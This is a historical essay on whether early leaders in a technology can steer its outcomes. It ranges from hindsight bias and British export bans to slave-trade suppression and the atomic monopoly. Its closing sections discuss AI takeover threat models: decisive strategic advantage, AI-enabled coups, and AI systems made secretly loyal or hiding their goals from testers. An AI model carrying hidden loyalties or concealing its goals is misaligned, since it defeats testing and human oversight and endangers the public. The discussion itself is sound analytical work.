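People who know how something ended tend to overestimate how likely that ending was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students an account of the war that broke out in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Students who were not told the result put the chance of a British victory at 34 per cent on average. Those who were told that the British had won, and were asked to estimate the chance from the same account, put it at 57 per cent. Students who were falsely told that the Gurkhas had won put the chance of a Gurkha victory at 38 per cent, compared with 21 per cent among those not told the result. Historians of industrialisation all know that it happened, so there is no uninformed group to compare their judgements with.

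Expertise is only partial protection. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2001) found that specialists who were strongly committed to a general theory, or who disliked leaving questions open, were more likely to reject near misses that threatened the theory. Tetlock et al. (1998) had earlier called this the "I was not almost wrong" defence in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*. The same kind of expert welcomed a near miss when it excused a failed prediction.

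Tetlock and Lebow then tested whether imagining alternatives could weaken these judgments. One experiment dealt with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which ended peacefully, and another with the West's rise to world dominance. For successive dates, experts estimated the probability of the actual outcome and the combined probability of all the alternatives. The two figures should add up to 100 per cent, and they came to only slightly more. The researchers also divided the alternatives into six specific ones, which for Cuba ranged from a small local clash to nuclear war, and asked for the probability of each. Those six estimates and the probability of the actual outcome added up to well over 100 per cent.

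For example, an expert might put the chance of a peaceful end to the crisis at 75 per cent and of anything worse at 25 per cent, but then give each of the six violent endings 10 per cent, which brings the total to 135 per cent. Each ending seems possible once someone has pictured it, and few people then lower their other estimates to bring the total back to 100 per cent.

Hindsight therefore makes the past look too fixed, while detailed counterfactuals can make it look too open. Goldstone's account of 1688 appeared in *Unmaking the West* (2006), a book of such counterfactuals edited by Tetlock, Lebow and the historian Geoffrey Parker, so readers should probably not find it more plausible just because it is vivid. They should be equally wary of the feeling that cotton mills in Lancashire were only a matter of time. The best check on both biases is evidence from before the event, such as the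 French attempts at a jenny or forecasts written at the time.

### What the economists expected

Adam Smith was as well placed as anyone to see the Industrial Revolution coming. He taught at the University of Glasgow while James Watt was its instrument maker. *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) explains how growth can come from dividing up work. In its example, ten men in a workshop make 48,000 pins a day, while one man working alone might not make 20. But Smith mentions the steam engine mainly to tell a story about a boy who tied a string to a valve so that it would open by itself while he played.

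Smith expected each country to stop growing once it had acquired the "full complement of riches" that its soil, climate and position allowed. Wages and profits would then both be low. He thought China had perhaps reached the limit that its laws permitted. His forecasts were better when he could extend a visible trend. He suggested that America might pay more tax than Britain in little more than a century, and the American economy did overtake Britain's in about that time.

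Thomas Malthus was gloomier. In 1798 he supposed that Britain had seven million people and enough food for them, that an unchecked population would double every 25 years, and that food production could at best rise by the same fixed amount in each period:

| Years from start | People, if unchecked (millions) | People the food could support (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 25 | 14 | 14 |
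| 50 | 28 | 21 |
| 75 | 56 | 28 |
| 100 | 112 | 35 |

Malthus concluded that hunger, disease or late marriage would always limit population to what the food supply could support, and so keep most people poor. But by 1901 Great Britain had about 37 million people, fed partly on imported grain, and they lived much better than their ancestors had. His description fit earlier centuries quite well but was ceasing to be true when he published it.

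David Ricardo reached a similar conclusion in 1817 by reasoning about land. In his example, the same labour and capital grow 100 quarters of corn on the best land, 90 on the next best and 80 on the third. If the workers need 60 quarters to live on, the profit is 40 quarters while farmers use only the best land. When the population grows and farmers have to plough the third grade too, the profit falls to 20 quarters on all the land, because landlords can charge the extra yield of the better land as rent. Eventually profits are too low for anyone to invest. Ricardo thought England was still far from that point, and that machinery and imported food could delay it.

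All three expected land to set the limit because it supplied nearly everything people used, including firewood and fodder for horses. Coal let Britain draw on energy accumulated underground over millions of years. They knew about coal, but Smith and Ricardo died before steam had much effect on the economy as a whole. The poet Erasmus Darwin, a friend of Watt and Boulton, was better at foreseeing what the machines would do. In 1791 he predicted that steam would soon pull barges and drive fast carriages, though he also expected it to power flying chariots.

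### Ricardo's change of mind

Ricardo had believed that machinery benefits everyone once displaced workers have found other jobs. In the third edition of his *Principles* (1821), he added a chapter saying he had been wrong.

In his example, an employer has £20,000 of capital, with £7,000 in buildings and equipment and £13,000 for the year's wages. The workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000, which leaves him a profit of £2,000 to live on. One year he has half of them build a machine worth £7,500, while the other half produce necessities worth £7,500. After spending his usual £2,000, he has only £5,500 left for wages.

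| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and machines | £7,000 | £14,500 |
| Available for wages | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Annual profit | £2,000 | £2,000 |

The employer is no worse off, so he has no reason to stop, but more than half the wages have gone. Ricardo concluded that workers who thought machines often harmed them were not merely prejudiced. He still opposed discouraging machinery, because he expected capital to move abroad, where British workers would get no benefit from it. He also thought that most machines arrived gradually, and that cheaper goods would let owners save more and eventually hire again.

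The example proves that harm is possible but does not show how common it is. Even so, Ricardo had identified the danger while most hand-loom weavers still had work, so economists could sometimes foresee who might lose from a technology. But the stocking knitters and croppers had worked out much of this earlier, since the first Luddite raids came ten years before he wrote.

### Coal, climate and smallpox

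Phyllis Deane writes in *The first industrial revolution* that Britain made its breakthrough "without the advantages of either planning or foresight". Garfinkel asks whether anyone could have done something useful with more foresight.

Climate change is the largest long-run effect of coal that a planner might have wanted to prevent. Joseph Black, a chemist and friend of both Smith and Watt, identified carbon dioxide in the 1750s and knew that burning charcoal produced it, but he could not have known that it would warm the planet. Eunice Foote and John Tyndall showed in the 1850s that the gas absorbs heat, and in 1896 Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the amount in the air would raise temperatures by five or six degrees. He expected the doubling to take thousands of years, and later wrote that a warmer climate would be pleasant.

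If Black had known all of this in 1780, he could have asked Parliament, which already taxed coal that came to London by sea, for a higher tax on all coal. But people had released well under 1 per cent of today's total fossil-fuel emissions by 1850, so even a complete ban in Britain until then would have had little direct effect on the climate. Such a ban would have mattered only if it had changed what other countries did later, and they had coal of their own. If it had delayed industry everywhere, it would probably have delayed climate science and solar panels too.

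By 1865 people had much better information about coal, and the economist William Stanley Jevons used it to make a careful forecast. In *The Coal Question*, he noted that British consumption was growing by about 3.5 per cent a year, which would take it from 83.6 million tons in 1861 to 2,607 million tons in 1961. He argued that Britain could not mine so much cheaply and would lose its industrial lead to countries with larger coalfields, above all the United States. He advised the government to pay off the national debt while coal was still cheap. British output peaked at about 290 million tons in 1913. Jevons was right that America would take the lead but wrong about the quantities, partly because he did not expect oil to replace much coal. His advice was still sensible, because a smaller debt would have helped Britain whatever happened to its mines.

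The best counterexample to Garfinkel is Edward Jenner's prediction about vaccination. In 1796 Jenner, a Gloucestershire doctor, showed that infecting a boy with cowpox protected him from smallpox. By 1801 he was predicting that vaccination would wipe out the disease, and in 1980 the World Health Organization declared that it had. He could foresee this lasting benefit almost two centuries ahead because he was aiming at one fixed goal that nobody had reason to resist for long, whereas a better steam engine had thousands of different uses. How much depended on Jenner is less clear. A Dorset farmer, Benjamin Jesty, had given his family cowpox in 1774, so another doctor would probably have taken up the idea within a few decades. But smallpox was killing hundreds of thousands of Europeans a year, and even a short delay would have led to a great many more deaths.

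## What Britain could do with its industrial lead

Jenner knew what he wanted but had to rely on other people to spread vaccination around the world. After 1815 the British government had far greater means, backed by the world's most advanced industry and by far the largest navy. It tried to stop foreigners from copying British machines, but this proved impossible. It also set out to end the Atlantic slave trade, which took sixty years.

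### Bans on emigration and machine exports

In the 1690s Parliament banned the export of stocking frames, the knitting machines that the Luddites later broke. In 1719 it outlawed enticing skilled workers abroad. From 1750 a recruiter risked a £500 fine and a year in prison for each worker. A worker who ignored an order to come home could lose his property in Britain and his nationality. Between 1774 and 1786 Parliament banned the export of machines for making cotton, linen and woollen cloth, and then of tools for making metal goods, paper, glass and pottery.

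Foreign governments recruited British workers anyway. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* describes John Holker, a Catholic from near Manchester who spent decades working for the French government. He obtained samples and tools from England and tempted experienced workers to France. Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution* quotes Holker's complaint that French employers sometimes abandoned these workers after learning their secrets.

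In *Damming the Flood*, Jeremy (1977) studied the records of the Board of Trade, which coordinated the enforcement of these laws, and found that the policy became more contradictory and harder to enforce over time, despite the officials' ingenuity. Artisans could leave by lying under oath. In January 1817 Samuel Mearbeck, who had brought his cutlery tools to Boston, wrote to his mother that customs officers there had asked how he got away from England without swearing falsely. He replied with a line from a satirical poem that blames whoever imposes an oath, and the officers laughed and asked him to repeat it so they could write it down.

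Machines were harder to disguise than people, but exporters could put them on a ship bound for another British port and then send them abroad. They could also ship a machine in pieces. In an 1843 Commons debate recorded in Hansard, a speaker said that seizing the pieces did little good because hardly anyone else wanted part of a machine, so the owners could buy the pieces back for a nominal sum and export them. The speaker also complained that the ban covered old and clumsy machines but left out new and valuable ones. Exporters could also buy insurance against discovery, according to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post about Jeremy's article.

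Samuel Slater took British spinning technology to the United States without carrying a machine. He had served an apprenticeship at a Derbyshire cotton mill owned by Jedediah Strutt, a partner of Richard Arkwright, who had patented the water-powered spinning frame. In 1789, aged 21, Slater sailed for New York posing as a farm labourer. Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant, owned some spinning machines that did not work properly. Slater rebuilt them from memory with the help of local craftsmen, and by the end of 1790 he was spinning cotton by water power in Pawtucket.

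In a later book, Jeremy found that cotton spinning, power-loom weaving, calico printing and woollen manufacturing all crossed the Atlantic successfully despite the laws. By the early nineteenth century, technology was moving in both directions. The economist Joshua Rosenbloom writes that the United States was the world's second-largest textile producer by the middle of the century, and that Americans led the development of ring spinning, a faster method than the one most British mills used.

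William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, left Britain in the 1790s and worked in Russia and Sweden. In 1799 he began building wool-spinning machines for manufacturers in Verviers, in what is now Belgium. The region was then part of France, so Napoleon's blockade later protected him from British competitors. In 1817 his son John opened a works at Seraing, near Liège, that later made steam engines and locomotives. John reportedly boasted that he had every new English invention there within ten days of its appearance.

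A simple example shows why the emigration laws were so hard to make work. Suppose 1,000 people know how to build a machine, and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of emigrating each year. The chance that at least one leaves in a year is over 99 per cent. If a strict law cuts each person's chance by 90 per cent, the chance that at least one leaves is still 39 per cent in one year and 92 per cent in five.

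Foreign mill owners often needed many British workers, to run the machines as well as build them, and thousands went. Grace's Guide cites evidence to a parliamentary committee that about 16,000 British artisans registered in Paris in 1822 and 1823, when the ban was still in force. James Lever, a cotton worker, earned £2 a week at a French mill instead of 34 shillings, about 18 per cent more, but he came home, partly because he preferred English food.

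Parliament let artisans emigrate freely from 1824 but kept the ban on exporting many machines, although the Board of Trade could license exceptions. A mechanic could therefore go to France and legally build a machine that his employer was banned from sending there. Hansard's *exportation of machinery* records a speaker who could not see why the law should treat machines differently from the men who made them. Many textile manufacturers wanted to keep the ban because they feared foreign competition, while machine-makers wanted the foreign orders. In August 1843 a supporter of repeal told the Lords, according to Hansard, that prohibition was "literally impracticable and impossible", and Parliament abolished it that month.

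The bans probably caused some delay, since smuggling cost money and the penalties must have deterred some people. It is hard to say how much, because foreign manufacturers also faced cheap British yarn and a shortage of skilled workers. But the laws did not stop other countries from building their own industries.

### Britain's share of world manufacturing

The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated in 1982 how world manufacturing output was divided:

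| Year | Britain | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 4.3% | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| 1860 | 19.9% | 7.2% | 4.9% |
| 1880 | 22.9% | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| 1900 | 18.5% | 23.6% | 13.2% |
| 1913 | 13.6% | 32.0% | 14.8% |

The early figures are rough, because Bairoch had to estimate the output of millions of hand-workers in Asia. Britain's share peaked around 1880, more than a century after the first cotton mills. From then until 1913, British output grew by almost three-quarters, while world output nearly tripled.

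This fall was hard to avoid. Britain had only about 2.5 per cent of the world's people in 1913, and its share of manufacturing was still more than five times its share of population. No policy could have permanently kept larger countries from industrialising. The United States also overtook Britain in output per worker, and the reason for that is less obvious.

### Leading sectors and diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries get ahead more by spreading a general-purpose technology widely through their economies than by dominating a new, fast-growing industry. The usual explanation is that a country gets ahead by earning monopoly profits from such an industry, which political scientists call a leading sector. Cotton was the leading sector of the early nineteenth century, and chemicals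 was one of the leading sectors of the late nineteenth.

The difference is partly one of size. If a leading sector makes up 4 per cent of an economy and its productivity grows by 10 per cent a year, it adds 0.4 percentage points to the economy's annual growth. A general-purpose technology that raises productivity by only 1.5 per cent a year adds 0.9 points if it does so in industries that make up 60 per cent of the economy.

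Ding applied this to Britain and the United States in a Stanford HAI interview, *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race for AI* (2022). In the 1780s the ironmaster Henry Cort developed puddling, a way to make wrought iron cheaply. Ding thinks puddling had its main effect after about 1815, when engineers used cheap iron to build precise machines for many industries. By the usual explanation, it should not have mattered much, because iron goods were a small part of British exports and earned few monopoly profits. Ding credits British societies and institutes with training mechanics and connecting them with scientists and entrepreneurs.

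Between 1870 and 1914, American manufacturers used machine tools, which cut and shape metal, to make standard parts that would fit any copy of a product. Factories could then assemble goods without filing each part by hand. Britain, France and Germany had more advanced science and also made sophisticated machine tools, but American firms used such tools in far more industries. Germany led the world in chemicals and trained many mechanical engineers, though Ding thinks their training was too theoretical. He also thinks Britain trained too few mechanical engineers.

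Congress had helped with the training through the Morrill Act of 1862, which gave federal land to the states to fund colleges that would teach farming and "the mechanic arts". Within a few decades the country had more than a hundred universities, many of which were training engineers. Congress intended to spread technical skill and had the means to do it, and the colleges have lasted. But its members could hardly have planned for the United States to overtake Britain, so there is a stronger case that they steered education than that they steered the balance of power.

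Japan is Ding's main example of a country that led in new industries without becoming the leading economy. Its firms dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. Ding thinks it didn't because American businesses in every sector used computers more. Ding and Dafoe (2023) calculated in *Engines of power* that the American rate of computer use was nearly double Japan's between 2000 and 2005.

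In *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews of Ding's book with his reply, the political scientist David Kang offers a simpler explanation, that Japan had too few people to match America's economy. He says Japan would have needed three times America's income per head. That figure is too high because he gives the United States 350 million people in the 1990s, when it had about 265 million. But Japan would still have needed twice America's income per head.

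Ding replies that Japan was a serious challenger in the early 1990s, when its income per head reached about 85 per cent of America's and its total output 71 per cent. These figures are inconsistent, because Japan had slightly less than half of America's population and so, at 85 per cent of its income per head, would have produced about 40 per cent as much. The 71 per cent figure presumably uses market exchange rates, at a time when the yen was very strong. Kang therefore seems right that Japan was unlikely ever to have the larger economy. The spread of computers better explains why American productivity pulled ahead again in the 1990s.

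Daniel Drezner, another reviewer, objects that people can identify a general-purpose technology only in retrospect, and that politicians following the theory would have to act decades before they saw a result. Ding answers that researchers can get some idea in advance by counting how many different kinds of patent mention a technology. He accepts that the delay makes his advice hard to follow, and adds that politics makes it harder, because the benefits of spreading a technology go to many people who each gain a little, whereas a leading industry can lobby for itself.

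Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen point out that Ding doesn't specify which kinds of training spread a technology well. Ding concedes this and says only that the successful kinds widened the supply of engineers. Judging a training system by whether the country succeeded would be circular, so the theory needs a way to identify good training without looking at the outcome before it can tell a government much about its own schools.

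### Electricity and military power

An industrial lead can also be a military one. Some scholars, including Drezner, argue that general-purpose technologies reduce military leads, because private firms develop them and sell them widely. Ding and Dafoe argue that these scholars confuse buying a device with being able to use it throughout an army. An army needs electricians, factories and power stations to use electricity everywhere, and it gets most of these from the civilian economy. A strong army in a country with a strong electrical industry can therefore extend its advantage.

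Armies and navies used electricity for telephones, radio, searchlights and the equipment that helped battleships aim their guns at long range. It also let factories produce more weapons. It did not produce the decisive weapons people had at first expected, such as the electric rays that one writer predicted in 1896 would revolutionise war. Putting electricity to use took decades. The US Navy could have started using radio in 1899 but did not fully integrate it for another 15 years, partly because senior officers feared losing their authority aboard ship.

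The army depended on civilian industry even for the kind of current it used. American coastal forts used direct current until 1898, although power companies were moving to alternating current. Keeping separate systems became expensive, and the army eventually adopted the civilian standard. It also had trouble keeping skilled men. Shortly before the First World War, it paid an electrician-sergeant about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100.

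Ding and Dafoe test their theory by comparing Britain with Russia. The Russian military was an early leader in some uses of electricity. Its electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War, and in 1877 Japan sent a delegation to learn from its experts. The Russian military also trained scientists, subsidised firms and tested new equipment. But Russia had no leading electrical company, and the First World War cut off its imports of vital parts. At Tannenberg in August 1914, German forces intercepted Russian marching orders, destroyed much of a Russian army and captured about 100,000 men.

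Russia's general poverty might explain this, so Ding and Dafoe also look at submarines, which had few uses outside war. The gap was smaller there. Russia launched the first submarine designed to lay mines in 1912. In the Baltic, British submarines sank 15 merchant ships during the war, and Russia's best class of submarine sank eight in 1916 and 1917. Ding and Dafoe conclude that Russia could master a narrow technology without a strong industrial base, but not one that the whole army needed.

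The comparison is suggestive but imperfect. Submarines of the time ran on electric motors under water, so their performance also depended on Russia's electrical skills. The number of ships each navy sank depended partly on how many targets it found. Two countries are also too few to separate one cause from all the others, and Ding and Dafoe acknowledge the limits of a single case.

Even if they are right, a lead in one technology does not guarantee a lead in the next. Britain had led in steam, and in 1914 it was far ahead of Russia in electricity, which was replacing steam. But German and American firms dominated the making of electrical equipment.

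### Suppressing the Atlantic slave trade

In March 1807 Parliament banned British subjects from the slave trade. British ships had recently been carrying almost 40,000 Africans across the Atlantic each year, more than any other country's. Foreign merchants could have taken over this business, so the government set out to stop them as well.

During the war with Napoleon, the law of war let the British navy capture enemy ships and search neutral ones. The navy lost that right when the war ended. In 1817 a British judge, Sir William Scott, ruled that the navy should not have seized a French slave ship, the *Louis*, because nobody could search another country's ships in peacetime without that country's consent.

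The government therefore obtained consent one country at a time. It paid Spain £400,000 and Portugal £300,000, and signed treaties that let each side's warships search the other's merchant ships. Courts with judges from both countries decided what to do with captured ships. The work went on for decades. Hansard for 2 August 1843, eight days before the Commons debated the ban on machine exports, lists slave-trade bills concerning Austria, Portugal, Chile and Mexico.

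Under the early treaties, officers could seize a ship only if they found captives on board, so some captains threw people into the sea when a warship approached. Later treaties let officers seize a ship that was merely equipped for the slave trade, with shackles or far more water casks than its crew needed. Spain agreed to this in 1835. Portugal refused, so in 1839 Parliament told the navy to seize Portuguese slave ships anyway.

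By the mid-1840s about 30 British warships were patrolling the African coast. Over half a century the navy captured about 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people. But traders shipped some three million Africans across the Atlantic after 1807, so the patrols freed only about one person for every twenty shipped.

Pressure on the countries that bought slaves worked better. Brazil had banned the trade in 1831 but did not enforce the law, and in the late 1840s it was importing more than 50,000 people a year. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and seized or burned slave ships. Brazil passed a new law that September and enforced it, and the trade had almost ended by 1852. The trade also ended because many Brazilians blamed slave ships for a yellow fever epidemic and some landowners feared revolts.

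The same methods would have been very dangerous against the United States. American governments refused to let British officers search American ships, so slave traders sailing to Cuba flew the American flag. In 1862, while fighting the slave states, Abraham Lincoln's government signed a treaty that allowed these searches. The last known slave ships reached Cuba a few years later.

In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), the political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimate that Britain lost about 5,000 lives in its campaign to suppress the slave trade, and nearly 2 per cent of national income a year from 1807 to 1867. Naval spending was less than half of the financial cost. Their figure also includes indirect losses, such as higher sugar prices and the trade that British merchants and planters lost to foreigners, which are much harder to estimate. The historian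 David Eltis counted only direct spending and found that Britain spent almost as much on suppression between 1816 and 1862 as it had earned from the slave trade in the 47 years before 1807.

Kaufmann and Pape use domestic politics to explain why the government kept up its patrols against the slave trade. Evangelical Anglicans and Protestants outside the Church of England cared intensely about the trade and often held the balance between the parties, so ministers who wanted their support had to keep paying for the patrols. The early winners in British industry did not set this goal, and many of them bought cotton grown by American slaves.

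Industry was also not the original source of the navy's power. The navy won at Trafalgar in 1805, before steam had much effect on the economy, and most of the ships on patrol used sails until the 1840s. But a growing economy helped Britain afford sixty years of spending, and Britain could put pressure on Portugal and Brazil more easily because they depended heavily on trade with it.

Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade meets three of the four conditions for steering fairly easily. Britain had considerable means, its leaders could foresee that ending the trade would spare people from enslavement, and the trade never resumed. Scholars disagree about whether the campaign meets the fourth condition, that the outcome could have been different.

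### Whether abolition depended on a few campaigners

Seymour Drescher showed in *Econocide* (1977) that Britain's Caribbean plantations were still growing and the slave trade was still profitable when Britain abolished it in 1807. This counts against Eric Williams's argument in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain abolished the trade when its plantations were in decline and it no longer needed them. If Williams were right, the campaigners would have changed little. The cost of the later campaign also counts against the idea that Britain was following its economic interests.

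In *Moral Capital* (2006), Christopher Leslie Brown argues that the American Revolution led Britons to organise against slavery, which many had thought wrong for decades without doing anything about it. British writers mocked the American colonists for demanding liberty while owning slaves, and the colonists replied that British merchants had brought the slaves to America. Slavery became a question of national honour, and after Britain lost the war, opposing slavery was a way to restore the country's reputation. The war also separated Britain from its mainland slaveholders, who might otherwise have joined the Caribbean planters in resisting abolition.

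Brown thinks such a movement might not have appeared without these events. MacAskill relies heavily on Brown's research to argue that the end of slavery itself was contingent. Supporters of this view can also point to the Netherlands, a rich trading country that had only a weak abolition movement and kept slavery in its Caribbean colonies until 1863.

Other evidence suggests that abolition would have come without the British campaigners. Pennsylvania began to abolish slavery gradually in 1780, Denmark decided in 1792 to end its slave trade, and the enslaved people of Saint-Domingue freed themselves by force. The United States banned the import of slaves from January 1808. But such changes were reversible, and Napoleon restored slavery in Guadeloupe. The American ban also left slavery itself to expand for another half-century.

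Britain could certainly have abolished the slave trade earlier or later than it did. In 1792 campaigners sent Parliament 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures, but the Lords delayed a bill to end the trade. In 1796 another bill failed in the Commons by 74 votes to 70 after several supporters stayed away, some reportedly to attend a new comic opera. British ships carried several hundred thousand more Africans before abolition passed. In 1806 the lawyer James Stephen helped devise a bill against supplying slaves to foreign colonies, which its supporters presented as a way to hurt Napoleon. The resulting law stopped a large part of the British trade and made the final vote for abolition much easier.

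Some countries would probably have turned against the slave trade in the nineteenth century whatever Britain did. It is much less likely that another country would have spent sixty years stopping everyone else. France was the only other country with a large enough navy for most of that time, and it had restored slavery in 1802. If Brazil had kept importing 50,000 people a year for another twenty years, a million more would have been enslaved. MacAskill's stronger claim, that slavery might have lasted to this day, is harder to support because it requires every later abolition movement to have failed too.

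### The American atomic monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and for the next four years no other country had one. That lead was much shorter than Britain's in industry, but long compared with the leads AI companies have held over one another. Some people thought it could give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals.

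The American atomic bomb did not stop the Soviet Union from tightening its hold on Eastern Europe or, in June 1948, from blocking the roads and railways to West Berlin. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but none of them could carry atomic bombs. The United States had only about 50 atomic bombs at the time, up from nine two years earlier. A few people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war while it was still defenceless against the bomb. Truman was unwilling to start such a war, and the American public would probably not have supported one so soon after the Second World War.

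The government had meanwhile tried to put atomic energy under international control. In March 1946 a committee led by the diplomat Dean Acheson and the administrator David Lilienthal proposed an agency that would own the world's uranium mines and the plants that could make material for bombs. Inspectors alone might miss a secret programme. But if only the agency could legally run such plants, finding one run by a national government would prove that the country was cheating.

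Truman asked Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations that June. Baruch added punishments that no country could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the system was working. Soviet diplomats wanted the weapons banned and existing bombs destroyed first, and they refused to give up their veto. In December a United Nations commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and it went no further.

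Britain gave up its own slave trade before asking other countries to do the same, whereas the American plan asked the Soviet Union to accept controls while the United States still had its bombs. Giving up the bombs first would have been much riskier than giving up the slave trade, and might not have helped. Stalin had ordered an urgent bomb programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan, and he was unlikely to let foreigners run Soviet mines and factories on any terms. Britain could also make progress by coercing weak countries one at a time, while control of the bomb required the agreement of the United States' strongest rival.

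American officials relied on secrecy instead, and it worked little better than the British machinery laws had. In August 1946 Congress banned the sharing of atomic secrets even with Britain. But Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, had already given the Soviet Union details of the design. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need up to twenty years to build a bomb, while many of his scientists expected about five. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date. The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American bomb the next month.

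*Silicon Sovereigns* contrasts the earlier plans with a more modest bargain that President Eisenhower suggested in 1953. Countries would share nuclear materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes, and the recipients would promise not to build bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957 and still inspects nuclear sites around the world. It doesn't own the mines or the plants, and it had no power to make the countries that already had bombs give them up.

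## Whether advanced AI would be easier to steer

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, and it still could not make the Soviet Union accept its terms. Some researchers think a lead of a few months in advanced AI could give its holder more power than that monopoly did. They also think AI could free leaders from relying on soldiers and workers who might refuse, and could keep a set of goals in force long after the people who chose them have died. If they are right, early winners would have far better means of steering than Napoleon or the British government had. Other researchers expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, and doubt that anyone will get this much control.

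### How a short lead can become a large one

If a leader and a follower both grow by a fraction g in each period, and the follower reaches every level T periods after the leader, the leader is (1 + g)^T times as large as the follower.

| Growth of both | Leader's head start | Leader's size compared with follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 4 months | 1.01 times |
| 2% a year | 20 years | 1.5 times |
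| Doubling every year | 4 months | 1.3 times |
| Doubling every month | 4 months | 16 times |

At 2 per cent growth a year, a country would need a 140-year head start for its economy to be 16 times as large as its rival's.

The table is only arithmetic, and it rests on the assumptions that one number can measure strength, that the follower never catches up by copying, and that growth can stay this fast for months. No economy has ever doubled in a month. A leader far ahead of each rival may also be smaller than all of them combined. If it were 16 times as large as each of 20 rivals, the rivals together would still be a quarter larger.

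Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, used similar reasoning to argue that one AI project could come to dominate the world even if progress was gradual. He assumed that AI would develop like the Industrial Revolution, with many firms and countries taking part, but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought that since industrialisation began, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have beaten the rest of the world, for example if the Germany of 1939 had been moved back to 1910. On these assumptions, a lead of between about four months and three years would give an AI project the same advantage. He thought an AI company could plausibly get that far ahead and keep its discoveries secret for long enough to use them.

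One reader objected that Germany's tanks would have run out of fuel, because the world could not have supplied enough in 1910. The same reader pointed out that the United States failed politically in Afghanistan despite an enormous technological lead. A technological lead is therefore a poor predictor of how much its holder can control.

Kokotajlo later identified a more basic mistake in his argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), where DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a company knows 300 useful things that its rivals do not. If the rivals discover 100 things a year, the company is three years ahead. If everyone's research becomes ten times faster, the same 300 discoveries put it less than four months ahead.

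He compares this to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most of the acceleration comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars, the gap in seconds shrinks. The wind stands for discoveries that everyone can use.

Faster growth gives the leader a bigger advantage only if the follower's delay shrinks by less than growth speeds up. Monthly doubling is about 420 times as fast as growth of 2 per cent a year. If a 20-year head start shrank by the same factor, it would last 17 days, and the leader would still be only 1.5 times as large as the follower.

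Kokotajlo thought this could happen, because spying and leaks depend partly on people and would probably not speed up as much as research. He still considered a decisive advantage more likely with AI than in the past, though he was unsure. He guessed that doing 30 per cent of the important research at the start of a transition lasting several years would probably be enough for one company to gain such an advantage. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had criticised the original argument, agreed that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company might take over a government from within, through lobbying and activism, without fighting it.

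Speed would also weaken laws and organised pressure. Parliament took 31 years to get from the first Factory Act to one that inspectors could enforce. If AI changed working life in three years, campaigners would have no time to see one law fail and write a better one. A leader four months ahead would also have only about four months to decide how to use its lead.

### Leaders who no longer need people

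Napoleon fell in 1814 when his marshals refused to go on fighting, and Robespierre fell in 1794 when too few Parisians turned out to save him. Factory owners also depended on other people's cooperation, which skilled workers withdrew when they went on strike. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could free a ruler from this dependence. The paper uses the term for systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can also control robots. Even dictators now need soldiers, officials and workers, which spreads power through society. A leader who could replace these people with loyal machines would no longer need their consent.

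Loyal machines would also make a plot easier to hide. Suppose a coup needs 1,000 people and each of them independently has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that it stays secret is about 1 in 23,000. If AI reduces the number of people needed to ten, that chance rises to about 90 per cent.

A head of state might not have to hide anything. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country buys robot soldiers in a hurry because tension with a rival is rising. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict, so some of the robots follow illegal orders.

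The head of an AI company could work more secretly. After replacing engineers with obedient AI systems, he could tell these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would build the same loyalty into the next, until the army bought systems that were loyal to him. Researchers have already built AI models that hide their goals until they have a chance to act on them. Careful testing might catch a secret loyalty, but the company could be much better at hiding it than the government was at finding it.

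A small group might also keep the best systems for itself and use them to design weapons or break into existing military robots. A few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when nobody else intervened, so the group would not have to defeat the whole army.

The argument depends on machines that can do the work. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and could eventually cost less than $1, but robots would first have to become much more capable. The argument also depends on governments putting AI in charge of important institutions without adequate safeguards. Forethought expects competition between countries, the same pressure Dafoe describes, to push them to do this.

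A coup leader might not stay in control either. If the AI systems didn't have the goals their developers intended, they might help with the coup and then seize power themselves. Similarly, Sieyès recruited Bonaparte to help overthrow the French government in 1799, and Bonaparte then took power for himself.

Ordinary people could lose influence without a coup. In a 2021 essay, *Is Democracy a Fad?*, Garfinkel suggested that democracy has been common only briefly and may depend on conditions that automation would remove. By taking away workers' power to strike, automation would weaken the kinds of groups that forced through the Factory Acts, while giving early winners more control.

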